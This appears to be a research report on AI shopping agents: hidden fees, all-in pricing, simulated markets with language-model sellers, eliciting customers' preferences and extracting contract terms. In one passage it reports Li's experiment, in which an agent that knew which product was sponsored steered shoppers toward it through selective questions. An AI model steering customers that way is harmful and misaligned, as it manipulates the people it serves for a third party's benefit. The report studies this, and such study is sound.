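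In Agarwal and colleagues' model, sellers fully recover a lost fee under either of two conditions, neither of which held for credit cards. Under perfect competition, sellers have no profit to give up, so they must replace any revenue they lose. If customers notice every fee, they care only about the total, so a seller that loses a $10 fee can add $10 to its price without losing business.

If most customers used agents that counted every charge, the second condition might hold. Limiting a fee would then do little for those customers, because sellers would move the charge into the headline price and the total would stay the same. People who shopped without an agent would still benefit from seeing the charge earlier.

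### When sellers must show the full price

All-in pricing rules let sellers charge what they like but require them to show the total from the start. The rules target drip pricing, where a seller shows a low price first and adds mandatory fees later in the purchase. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops serve AI agents, cites field experiments in which people bought more items, and better ones, when fees were revealed late. People also tended to stick with a choice based on a low initial price after they saw the full price.

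Short-term rentals are a natural test of these rules. According to Fortune, cleaning fees and other charges can add as much as 25% to the cost of an Airbnb stay. Skift (2024) reported that Airbnb's American customers saw the nightly rate first and could switch on a total. From 1 July that year, customers in California saw the total before taxes immediately because of the state law SB 478. A federal rule covering short-term lodging and live-event tickets followed in May 2025. Airbnb's *Total price display is now standard for guests worldwide* announced the same display for everyone and noted that almost 17 million guests had used the optional version over two years.

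Even under the federal rule, the first total on the page may leave out taxes and other government charges, provided the seller discloses them before the customer agrees to pay. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that a page can comply by stating that tax is added at checkout. An agent with a $500 limit could not then determine from a $470 listing whether the total for the stay was within its limit.

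Airbnb began showing total prices earlier in the European Union. In *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, Tran, Madio and colleagues used that change to study how hosts respond. Hosts cut their cleaning fees by 2 to 4%, but those who had never charged one raised their nightly prices by 5 to 6%.

That second response makes sense given how the listings looked before. Suppose one flat costs €100 a night plus a €40 cleaning fee and another costs €112 a night with no fee. Over two nights the second is cheaper, at €224 against €240, but guests who saw only nightly rates would have thought it more expensive. Once the site shows totals, the second host can see that her flat is €16 cheaper. If she raises her price by 5% and the other host cuts his cleaning fee by 3%, her flat is still cheaper, at €235 against €239. Guests can now compare the flats properly, but anyone who would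 have chosen the second one anyway pays €11 more.

Hosts who raised nightly rates to compensate for the new display sometimes lost bookings, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas's summary of the European findings.

In two working papers from 2026, Yang studies how guests and hosts responded to California's SB 478, and Jin, Wagman and Xing study price transparency and consumer welfare in short-term rentals. Huang and Xiao cite both for the claim that all-in pricing shifts fee revenue rather than eliminating it. The European results are consistent with that claim. However, Huang and Xiao give no figures for how much of the revenue shifted or which guests paid it.

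### When assistants count and cancel the fees

An assistant that adds up the fees gives one customer much of the benefit that an all-in pricing rule gives everyone, and it may also be able to cancel some fees. Sellers who depend on fees will presumably respond. Few people use such assistants yet, so the most detailed evidence on that response comes from Huang and Xiao's simulated car-hire market. In that market, an assistant can cancel the pre-selected add-on online, but only the renter can avoid the refuelling charge, by filling the tank.

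Each market has 200 renters and six sellers. The language model Qwen3.8-27B plays the renters and their assistants, and Gemma-4-31B plays the sellers. A renter has one day of appointments and errands, and pays $120 for taxis if she fails to book a car. In every period, each seller sees its own accounts and a recommendation from a pricing tool. The seller then sets its daily rate and both charges, decides how prominently to print them, and can make cancellation harder. A seller that lists both charges and adds no obstacles to cancelling earns a transparency badge.

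Huang and Xiao first run the market for eight periods without assistants, then make several copies and run each for another 24 periods. One copy continues without assistants. In another, half the renters get an assistant and the sellers are free to respond. A third also has assistants, but its sellers must keep their old prices and terms. All the copies use the same renters, schedules and random draws, so differences between them reflect the assistants or the sellers' response rather than luck. The main results come from 30 such markets in which the assistants are allowed to cancel the add-on.

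When sellers couldn't respond, assistants reduced their users' spending by $13.7 a day. When sellers could respond, the saving in the final eight periods was $8.7. Sellers therefore took back about a third of the saving.

A lower bill accounts for $5.0 of the remaining $8.7, and the other $3.7 comes from having a car at all. Renters without an assistant sometimes ran out of free hours before finishing a booking, and took taxis on about 15% of days. This almost never happened with an assistant. Huang and Xiao warn that failing to finish a booking is a weakness of the language model and may be less common in people. In that case, the saving would be closer to $5 on daily spending of around $100.

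Sellers raised their daily rate by $4.4 but reduced both charges, and by the end about one in five charged no fees in any given period. They recovered roughly 55% of the fee revenue they had lost, with a margin of error from about 24% to 86%. The market hadn't settled when the simulation ended, as prices were still moving by about $2 from one period to the next.

Before running the market, Huang and Xiao made a forecast using a simpler version without language models. Its renters, assistants and sellers followed fixed rules based on measured behaviour, and the sellers always did what the pricing tool recommended.

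| Outcome | Forecast from fixed rules | Market with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Users' saving on the first day | $13.8 | $13.3 |
| Users' saving after sellers respond | $5.6 | $8.7 |
| Rise in the daily rate | $9.6 | $4.4 |
| Lost fee revenue recovered | 66% | 55% |
| Extra daily cost to people without assistants | $3.6 | $0.4 |

Sellers raised their rates, as forecast, but by less than half the predicted amount. The language models playing the sellers followed the tool's advice on fees only about a quarter of the time. Real firms also ignore their software, so their response could be similarly mild. It is equally possible that these models are bad at running a business and that a company with a pricing department would do better.

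### People without assistants

The shrouding model predicts that people without assistants will pay more, because sellers will raise the daily rate to replace the fees that assistants cancel. If the add-on earns sellers $10 per renter and assistants cancel it for half of renters, sellers must raise the rate by $5 for everyone.

To look for this, Huang and Xiao followed a tenth of the renters who never received an assistant. Their spending rose by $0.4 a day (95% confidence interval −$0.6 to $1.3), and the forecast of $3.6 is well outside that range. Sellers charged a higher rate, but many also stopped billing the add-on, which removed it for renters with and without assistants. The share of rentals on which renters without assistants paid the add-on was 30 percentage points lower.

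This is encouraging, but the average combines two sets of markets with different results. In the first ten markets, people without assistants paid $1.7 a day more, and the interval just excluded zero. In the next twenty, they paid $0.3 less, and the interval included zero. Combining all thirty gives the reported $0.4. Huang and Xiao planned the additional markets in advance, so they probably did not keep adding markets until the burden disappeared. Oddly, their discussion of limitations describes a twenty-market replication as still running when they submitted the paper.

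The bigger problem is that the simulated renters read far more small print than real ones do, which gives sellers less reason to hide fees. Huang and Xiao had set a test beforehand to screen out unrealistically diligent readers, and the model failed it. They went ahead under a fallback plan and limited their conclusions to a market of "tireless readers who under-execute".

One variation kept the language-model sellers but replaced these renters with simpler ones who never read the terms. The cost to people without assistants was then $5.6 a day, and half the sellers obstructed cancellation. This version ran in few markets, and the interval around the $5.6 includes zero, so the figure could be noise. But its renters most resemble real ones and its result is close to what theory predicts, so the main finding of no detectable burden probably shouldn't reassure anyone about a market where most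 people don't read the terms.

The sellers' behavior also depended on which language model played them. When Huang and Xiao changed only that model, 87% of sellers in a given period charged no fees and none obstructed cancellation. In six other markets, they announced that the pricing tool would set the fees, and the share of sellers charging no fees rose from 19% to 89%.

Assistants were worth less with so few fees to cancel. Over the whole run, the saving from having one fell from $10.4 to $5.1 a day. Average spending by people with assistants rose from $90.9 to $94.7. So their earlier advantage came partly from fees that other people were paying. A company that promotes its assistant as a way to avoid fees would lose business if sellers stopped charging them. Help with completing a booking kept more of its value.

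### Blocking the assistant

Sellers can also respond by obstructing the assistant when it tries to cancel. In Huang and Xiao's market, they can put a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep software out) in front of the cancellation page, add a confusing series of confirmation screens, or accept cancellations only by phone. The phone requirement leaves renters with an assistant less likely to cancel in time than renters who have no assistant but can cancel online.

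Assisted renters fail to cancel in time on about 3% of rentals when they can cancel online, and on at least 87% when they must phone. A $12 add-on thus brings in an average of about $0.36 per assisted rental when renters can cancel online, and at least $10.44 when they must phone. Requiring a phone call therefore earns the seller around $10 more per assisted rental, before counting complaints and lost customers.

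Yet in the main market, an average of only about 0.3 of the six sellers obstructed cancellation, while 5.6 held the transparency badge. This is partly because renters treated the badge as worth about $6.50, and a seller that obstructs cancellation can't have one. Assistants valued it at only about $2, even though they are the ones that obstruction stops from cancelling. If assistants with the same preferences chose the car for everyone, sellers would lose less business by removing the online cancellation page.

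A comparison agent could correct this by adding the expected cost of failing to cancel to each seller's price. If it expects to fail 87% of the time at cancelling a $12 charge by phone, it should add $10.44 before ranking the offers. Sellers that block agents would then fall down the list by about as much as they hoped to gain. The agent would need to find out how cancellation works before it signs.

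Huang and Xiao think regulators should pay particular attention to the cancellation step, and point to retailers' lawsuits against buying agents and to websites that already block them. Their simulation can't establish how common phone-only cancellation would become, because the sellers' behaviour depended so heavily on which model played them. Regardless of the simulation's results, knowing that a fee can be cancelled is useful only to someone who can cancel it.

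### When every price is visible

Sellers may charge more in response to agents even when they hide no contract terms. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models buyers who can see every price but must make an effort to find out whether each seller meets their needs. A customer looking for a caterer, for example, may have to ask whether the firm is free on the day and can cook for a guest with an allergy. An agent can make each check easier, or it can check things that customers previously discovered only after paying.

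A buyer in the model gives each firm a score:

expected value of the purchase − price − (cost of a check ÷ chance of passing it)

The last term is the average amount spent on checks for each suitable firm found. If a check costs £2 and one firm in four passes, this term is £8. The buyer checks firms in order of their score and buys from the first that passes. Cutting the cost of a check to £0.50 lowers the term to £2, which makes more firms worth checking. With more firms in contention, buyers end up at least as well off, even after firms adjust their prices. Lucier and colleagues prove this for markets in which all the firms that remain in contention are equally good.

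More thorough checks can raise prices. Suppose ten caterers are free on the customer's date but only two can handle her guest's allergy. An agent that asks about allergies as well as dates reduces the competition from ten firms to two, and each of those two can charge more. The customer is less likely to get a meal that her guest can't eat, but Lucier and colleagues show that in some markets the higher prices outweigh the benefit of a better match.

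Both this theory and the car-hire simulation suggest that customers can keep some of the benefit of assistance after sellers respond. In Huang and Xiao's model, sellers raise the visible price because they are losing hidden fees. Lucier and colleagues' model has no hidden fees, and sellers raise the price when they face fewer suitable rivals. The theory assumes that all buyers have the same search tools and that no firm obstructs them, so it can't show what happens to people without agents or what a phone-only cancellation rule would do.

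*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes another model, with three products of different quality and an assistant that shows each customer the best two for her. A seller in this model may respond to being recommended more widely by keeping its price high. Suppose 100 customers would pay £40 for a middling coffee machine, and the assistant also shows it to 60 who would pay only £20. At £40 the seller takes £4,000. At £20 it sells to all 160 but takes only £3,200, so it keeps the price at £40. In some cases the assistant's recommendations raise the prices of both products that a shopping site sells itself.

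These results complicate the advice that an agent should learn as much as possible about its customer's needs. One person's request for a caterer who can handle an allergy won't change what caterers charge. But a popular agent that applied the same requirement by default to millions of customers, most of whom had no allergic guests, might raise prices for all of them. An agent should first find out what matters to each customer, then check those things.

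## Finding out what the customer needs before the search

A customer who asks an agent to "find me the cheapest broadband" has said what to buy and how to rank the offers, but little about herself. Before it searches, the agent has to work out what speed she needs, how long she will keep the contract and what she would pay extra for. It can ask her, infer the answers from her bills and past choices, or assume that she wants what most customers want.

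Anything the agent leaves out counts for nothing in the ranking. Suppose it ranks offers by an adjusted price:

adjusted price = expected cost − value to this customer of each feature on the list

If phone support isn't on the list, the agent subtracts nothing when a contract lacks it. Given two otherwise identical contracts, it will choose the one without phone support to save a penny. Leaving a feature off the list therefore has the same effect as recording that the customer doesn't care about it. Sometimes the customer doesn't care, but the agent should have a reason to think so.

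### Hard limits and trade-offs

A hard limit, such as no contract longer than 12 months, rules out any offer that breaks it, however cheap. A trade-off puts a price on a feature, such as £5 a month for good support. A £29-a-month contract with good support then has an adjusted price of £24 and beats a £25 contract without it, but a £31 contract with good support doesn't. If the agent had recorded good support as a hard limit, it would have rejected the £25 contract and paid £31, or even £50, for one with good support. Recording a hard limit as a trade-off is the worse mistake for something like medical cover, because the agent would give up the cover for a large enough discount.

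Customers often state a trade-off as if it were a limit. Someone who says "nothing over 12 months" may only want to avoid being stuck. If so, an 18-month contract with free exit would suit her. The agent can check by asking whether she would accept 18 months to save £100. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents work with users, includes users who are flexible about some of their preferences. An agent that can't satisfy every preference is supposed to find out which ones the user is willing to relax.

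The shopping agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) buys a product only if every listed feature matches the user's preferences, and otherwise buys nothing. That works for a jumper, but a household can't go without electricity, so an energy agent whose limits exclude every tariff needs to know which limit to relax first.

### Asking her

The agent has to ask about some things, such as whether the customer's landlord is thinking of selling, because only the customer can tell it. But people often can't answer questions about features they have never had to think about. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent's help. Participants saw one question about each of ten features and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least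 one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models on simulated shoppers who at first know only some of their preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given all the preferences at the start. When the shopper had to learn what she wanted, she and the model found the right item only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation. No model exceeded 56% in these conversations in any of the three product categories. The models could search well enough, but they taught the shoppers too little about the options.

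Customers' needs are probably harder to find out for contracts than for sweaters, since fewer people have opinions about tariffs. Asking a customer whether she would like a variable rate works poorly if she has never had one. An agent would do better to show her what last winter's bill would have been under a fixed tariff and under a variable one, then ask which she would have preferred.

The choice of question can also steer the purchase. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated shoppers choosing between two products, one of them sponsored. One agent, which knew which product was sponsored, asked the shopper a question, and a second agent, which didn't know, made the recommendation. When Li told the first agent to ask about the sponsored product's strength and not its rival's, the share of sponsored picks rose from 40% to 70%, even though the shoppers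 answered honestly. A milder instruction, which said the platform would benefit from sponsored picks but told the agent to stay helpful, had no effect. The products and preferences were artificial, so the size of the effect means little for real shops. Auditors should still check an agent's questions as well as its recommendations.

### Inferring from bills and behaviour

A year of past bills gives the agent a household's electricity use more accurately than the customer could. Bank statements may also be a better guide than the customer to whether she will pay on time, because people misjudge their own future behaviour. Checking these records first saves her effort. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that when an agent handles several tasks for one person, they all draw on that person's limited attention, so looking up one answer leaves her more attention for other questions.

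Preferences are harder to infer than facts. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) describes two customers who book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. If a nightclub opens next door, only the first customer should move, but an agent that has only the booking history can't tell which customer it is serving. The agent can avoid this problem by recording the reason when the customer gives it.

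Language models can also infer too much from a few past choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms for a user and worked out how much extra the models would pay for each feature. After the researchers showed Gemini 3.1 Pro three earlier choices in which the user took the more expensive room, the amount it would pay for access to the hotel's club rose tenfold. The user might have chosen those rooms because she likes luxury, or because her employer was paying.

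A detailed description of the customer can also leak to sellers. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buying agent a description of a customer that included no budget, and had it discuss headphones with a seller's agent. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Its estimates rose by nearly one dollar for each dollar increase in the true maximum. Removing mentions of her job and lifestyle from the transcript made little difference, because the agent's questions and hesitations still revealed what she would pay. When the buying agent had only a confidential dollar limit, the estimates rose by 21 cents per dollar. So an agent can keep a full description for ranking offers, but it should avoid using that description to haggle where a published price list is enough.

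### Assuming what most people want

Defaults require no effort from the customer, and they are fine for many features. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives its shopping agent a useful test, which is whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has something specific in mind. Most people will accept a router in any colour, but they care how long the contract is.

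If nobody sets a default, the language model supplies one. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured some of these defaults in June 2025. They told six models to decide for a user whether to accept an inconvenience in return for payments from €0.10 to €1,000. The table gives the payment at which each model accepted half the time.

| Model | Wait an hour for an appointment | Walk 5 km | Wait an extra hour for food |
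|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 |

Four of these models would usually accept €7 for the user to spend an hour in a waiting room, and two would usually refuse. Small changes in wording mattered too. Mixtral's price for an hour's wait rose from €7.95 to €31.98 when Cedro and colleagues specified that the appointment was with a doctor. Most of the models also sometimes turned down free money, such as €1,000 for no wait.

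All six models are now out of date. Reusens and colleagues tested a newer one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and compared the models' valuations with those of guests in a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel. Gemini's choices were the most consistent of the three, but they still differed from the guests'. Gemini valued the right to cancel at HK$439 a night, compared with HK$122 for the guests. It valued a harbour view at HK$264, compared with HK$771 for the guests. Guests at another hotel would give other figures, so these aren't a standard of correctness. But if a customer said nothing about views or cancellation, Gemini would apply its own valuations without the customer knowing.

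Telling the model that the customer wants to save money can replace one bad default with another. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student travelling on as small a budget as possible, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time and ignored everything else, including whether the student could cancel. A request like "Find me the cheapest" is likely to have a similar effect. If cancellation was the only other difference between rooms, the cheaper one was usually the right choice, because prices went up in steps of HK$400 and leisure travellers in the hotel study valued cancellation at only HK$115. But for a student whose plans often change, ignoring cancellation could be an expensive mistake.

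Agents also tend to choose low-priced products when their instructions don't mention money. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) sent four web agents, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, to copies of well-known websites with instructions such as "buy headphones". On average the agents picked headphones at the 9th percentile of price, milk at the 28th and shoes at the 42nd, though the study had few runs per product. They often gave price or star rating as the reason for a choice. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) suggest that such defaults could make demand more uniform if millions of customers rely on the same few models.

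### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if

chance that the answer changes the choice × average gain when it does > customer's effort in answering

A question is useful only if its answer could change the agent's choice. For example, Provider B costs less in total than Provider A whether the customer stays for two years or moves after 14 months, so an agent choosing between the two does not need to ask about moving.

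Now add Provider C, which charges a fixed £22 a month for 24 months and £20 for each month left if she leaves early.

| | Provider C | Provider B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays for two years | £528 | £648 | C, by £120 |
| She moves after 14 months | £508 | £378 | B, by £130 |

Suppose that one customer in five moves. If the agent doesn't ask about this, it should pick C, which is cheaper by 0.8 × £120 − 0.2 × £130 = £70 on average. If it asks a customer who knows her plans, there is a 20% chance she will say she is moving, in which case the agent switches to B and saves her £130. The question is therefore worth 0.2 × £130 = £26 on average. If she would pay £1 to avoid spending a minute answering it, the agent should ask.

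A vague answer is worth much less. B is the better choice only if the chance of moving is above 48%. If she says it's fifty-fifty, the agent switches to B, but the expected gain is only £5. If she says "probably not", the agent stays with C and gains nothing by asking.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent around this rule. A language model estimates how likely each possible need is, simulates answers to each candidate question and calculates how much they would improve the agent's choices. The agent asks the most valuable question, updates its estimates and stops when no remaining question is worth the effort. In tests that included booking flights and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did less well when the penalty for each question was very high. In one guessing game at the highest penalty,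 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked questions scored zero. A cap on the number of questions would be a sensible precaution.

The rule should also allow for mistakes that the customer can easily correct. If she can return a kettle free of charge, the agent may as well choose one and let her object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that considers later corrections when deciding whether to ask. On household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so builders shouldn't expect more reasoning to make a model check with the customer more often.

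To apply the rule to contracts, the agent needs to look at a sample of offers before it decides what to ask. Without the prices of B and C, it couldn't have worked out how much the question about moving was worth. It also can't value a question that nobody has thought of, which is a reason to start from a list of features that have caught out other customers.

### Why customers may trust the result too much

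Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried a much more thorough approach with 12 people in the UK. Each completed a survey about their values, home and household, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of that person. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected their descriptions and compared the agent's answers to three energy questions with their own. Where the answers differed, they revised the description. Many liked the idea of handing over the work, and one said, "I cannot get my head around energy tariffs".

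Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about new situations, including special tariffs for struggling households and slower charging for electric cars when renewable power is scarce. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Yet the agents' answers matched the participants' only some of the time, and for some participants hardly at all. The agents never chose "neither", though participants sometimes did. Whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides on slower charging, the agent was for it and the participant against it. The participants worried about needing the car in a hurry, which hadn't come up in the interviews.

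Fell argues that taking part worked as an "overtrust engine". Participants had helped to build the agent and had watched it get questions wrong, then get them right after a correction. Its general statements sounded personal, and some participants preferred its answers to their own. They never saw how it did on the new questions. With 12 people and one model, the study can't show how common such overtrust is. People's own views on unfamiliar subjects also shift from week to week. One participant opposed the special tariffs in the interview, so Fell updated the agent to oppose them, but the participant was neutral by the later survey.

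A customer's satisfaction with her agent is therefore weak evidence that it has identified what she needs. A better test is to show her two or three pairs of real tariffs that were not used in the interview, ask which she would choose from each pair, and compare her choices with the agent's.

### What to write down

The agent should keep what it learns in a requirements record that the customer can read and change. This record doesn't give the agent permission to buy, a distinction *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) makes in its title. The amounts below are examples.

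| | Household energy | Travel insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Yearly use and time of day; meter and payment method; solar panels or an electric car | Travellers' ages and medical conditions; destinations and dates; cover they already have |
| Hard limits | No contract over 12 months; nothing that could leave an ill person without heating | Emergency medical cover; skiing included; an excess of no more than £250 |
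| Trade-offs | £5 a month for better support; £60 a year for a fixed price | £15 for baggage cover; £10 for a quicker claims process |
| Possible changes | Moving house; a new baby; buying an electric car | Cancelling the trip; adding a second one |

The energy column reflects how tariffs differ. The Belgian supplier Luminus, for example, offers households fixed and variable prices with different contract lengths and service features (*Consumer empowerment*, 2026). The column also reflects what Fell's participants wanted their agents to know. One had a health condition that made turning down the heating risky. Another would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows", a preference no agent would have inferred from a bill.

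Each entry also needs a source and a date. The agent should give more weight to "exit fee no higher than £50: hard limit, customer said so on 3 December" than to "exit fee no higher than £50: assumed". When two offers are close, the agent can first ask about the assumed entries that would reverse their order if wrong. Facts that an insurer will rely on, such as a medical condition, should come from the customer or her documents and never from a guess, because the insurer could reject her claim over a wrong answer. Since most energy and insurance contracts are for a household, the agent should also find out who else lives there and whether they would give the same answers.

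## Extracting every charge and condition from the offer

Once the agent knows what the customer needs, it has to find out what each seller is offering. Broadband companies usually spread that information across four documents. The listing gives the headline price and the speed. The order page gives the amount due today and shows any extras the seller has already ticked. A price list, or tariff sheet, contains the smaller charges, such as the late-payment fee. The full terms cover price rises, renewal and leaving.

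The agent should save dated copies of all four, which means following the order to the last screen before payment and stopping there. It then fills in the same list of fields for every offer and records the source wording and clause number next to each value. If it can't find a value, it enters "unknown" rather than zero.

The fixed list makes omissions easier to spot, because a missing exit fee leaves an empty box, whereas a model's summary of the contract may leave the fee out without any sign that it is missing. An ordinary program can detect invented terms by searching the saved document for the copied wording. The table shows the list for a fourth broadband offer, from Provider D, with the copied wording left out to save space.

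| Field | Provider D | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 100 Mbps fibre with a router | Listing |
| Headline price | £21 a month by direct debit | Listing, footnote |
| Charges at the start | £10 to deliver the router | Order page |
| Pre-selected extras | Security software at £3 a month, which she can untick | Order page |
| Price changes during the term | None | Terms, 6.1 |
| Minimum term | 24 months from the day the line goes live | Terms, 2.1 |
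| Price after the term | £36 a month | Price list |
| Renewal | Monthly until she gives 30 days' notice | Terms, 2.4 |
| Exit fee | Unknown | Terms, 9.3, which refers to the price list; no fee there |
| How to leave | By phone or through the new provider | Terms, 9.1 |
| Contingent charges | Late payment £8; missed engineer visit £60; unreturned router £45 | Price list |
| Seller's right to change the contract | On 30 days' notice, after which she can leave free | Terms, 12.2 |
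| Promised service | At least 80 Mbps, or she can leave free | Terms, 4.3 |
| Cooling-off period | 14 days | Terms, 8.1 |

The agent would add different rows for other products. For travel insurance, these would be the excess, the limit on each kind of cover, the exclusions and the deadline for claims. For a hire car, they would be the deposit, the fuel rule and the most the renter could owe for damage.

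### When a value is missing

Provider D's terms mention an exit fee and refer the customer to a price list that doesn't include one. A fixed-term contract with no stated exit fee may give the customer no right to leave early, in which case she owes every remaining payment, so the missing fee doesn't show that leaving is free.

The agent can still work out a range for the fee. The lowest is zero, and the highest is the sum of the remaining payments, because she could keep paying for the unused line instead. If she moves after 14 months, ten payments of £21 remain, so leaving costs her between £0 and £210.

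By then she will have paid 14 × £21 + £10 = £304, assuming she unticked the software. Her total with D will be between £304 and £514, depending on the exit fee, compared with £378 for Provider B, which lets her leave without a fee. D could therefore be anywhere from £74 cheaper than B to £136 more expensive. If she stays for two years, D costs £514 whatever the exit fee is, less than B at £648 or Provider C at £528.

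The missing fee therefore matters only if she might move. In that case the agent should ask D for the figure in writing before it signs, since any fee above £74 makes B the better choice for a customer who moves after 14 months. If D doesn't answer, the agent should assume £210, as the careful buyers in Gabaix and Laibson's model would. This is harsh on an honest company that left the fee out by mistake, but the company can correct its price list.

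For some missing values, the worst case is a loss larger than the customer could bear. If a travel policy doesn't state how much medical cover it includes, the agent should treat it as having none.

The agent should also note why a value is missing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* rates a term "indeterminate" if the pages are readable but don't settle it, and "unknown" if there is no evidence either way. The agent has read both documents and they don't settle D's exit fee, so it should ask D. If the price list had failed to load, the agent would need to try again, perhaps through the customer's own browser.

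Many sites block agents that identify themselves. In the benchmark's pilot, three of four large merchants blocked such agents from their offer pages. In a wider check of 555 merchant sites, the agents couldn't read the home page at 105, including 43% of the 35 travel sites. A separate scan of 330 online shops could determine the full total at only 18. That low figure partly reflects pages the scan couldn't read, since it gathered enough evidence to rank only 115 of the shops.

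An agent can sometimes reject an offer without knowing its total price. One resort in the pilot gave no tax information but stated its cancellation rule exactly, and that rule was enough to reject the offer. An agent can save effort by checking the customer's hard limits first and looking for missing charges only in the offers that pass.

The agent could also guess the missing term from what other sellers do. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested six language models on 119 recent contracts, each with one clause masked, and the models identified the right clause 87% of the time. However, 15 contracts accounted for about three-quarters of the errors, and accuracy fell to 61% on indemnification, where the parties tend to negotiate their own terms. A model that guesses from common practice will do worst on unusual contracts, which are the ones an agent looking for hidden terms needs to catch.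 A second model may well make the same mistake, since all six models missed the same five contracts.

### Prices that grow before the checkout

Drip pricing is the main reason to follow the order as far as the payment screen. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment that the ticket resale site StubHub ran on several million visitors in August 2015. Half of its American visitors saw full prices from the start, as everyone had before. The other half didn't see StubHub's fee of roughly 15% until checkout.

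The group that saw the fee late spent almost 21% more. Its members were 14% more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought spent 5% more on average, partly because they chose seats nearer the stage. The group was also 45% less likely to complete a purchase after reaching the checkout, and more of its members went back to look at other tickets. Experience with the site reduced the effect only a little, as showing the fee late still raised spending by 15% among people with at least ten recorded visits. After the experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees late.

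An agent that applies a buyer's $100 budget to StubHub's listed prices can pick a $100 ticket, which costs $115 after the 15% fee. It should look for tickets listed at about $87 or less. Sorting StubHub's tickets by listed price would do less harm, because adding 15% to every ticket doesn't change their order. But the order could be wrong if the agent compared StubHub with a site whose listed prices include fees.

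Another experiment tested whether drip pricing makes people pay more for the same thing. Its 1,608 participants each had $15 to spend on real gift cards in an online marketplace, and the researchers varied how much of the price appeared at the start rather than at the end. Drip pricing generally raised the average price paid for identical cards by up to about 10%, and by 13% at most.

Some randomly chosen participants also had an automated assistant that pointed out a cheaper identical card and linked to it. The assistant reduced the incidence of overpayment by 63%, which made transparent pricing more profitable for the seller than drip pricing. Comparing these cards was easier than comparing broadband offers, since the cards were identical and all in one marketplace. But a broadband agent that records the order-page total for every offer can make the same kind of comparison.

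All-in pricing rules make this step easier where they apply, but they don't cover charges that depend on what the customer does later. The agent has to read the price list and the terms to find those.

### How well models read contracts

Language models read household bills very well. Gómez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small on Spanish electricity bills. With the best prompts, Gemini had an F1 score of about 98% and Mistral about 96%. F1 falls both when a model reports wrong values and when it misses right ones. Newer models have replaced both. An agent can therefore take last year's electricity use from a bill with some confidence.

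Contracts are harder to extract terms from. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 24 commercial contracts that lawyers had already labelled. The models had to extract 26 fields from each contract and copy the wording behind each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each had an overall F1 score of about 82%, and GPT-5.4 scored 78%. A specialist model from the researchers' own company, Onit, scored 84%. The table gives F1 for the fields closest to those on a consumer's list.

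| Field | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to leave without giving a reason | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Notice needed to stop renewal | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Type of renewal | 87% | 77% | 81% |
| Length of renewal | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| How often payments are due | 40% | 63% | 51% |
| Total contract value | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Annual contract value | 44% | 48% | 25% |

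The models were good at finding whether a party could leave the contract but poor at stating what it was worth. Some of the low scores may be due to formatting, because the scoring didn't convert amounts of money to a standard form, and the sample was small. But a yearly cost often has to be worked out from a rate and a payment schedule, so it is safer for the model to extract both and for a program to calculate the cost.

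The contracts came from a pool chosen because nearly all the fields were present, so the test shows little about how models handle missing terms. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, tested that directly by asking four models to look for 41 types of clause in 510 commercial contracts. Gemini 3 Flash missed only 4.5% of the clauses that were present but reported 19% of those that were absent. Llama 3.3 70B missed more of the present clauses (18%) but reported fewer of the absent ones (8%). GPT-5.2 was wrong about 12% of the time on both.

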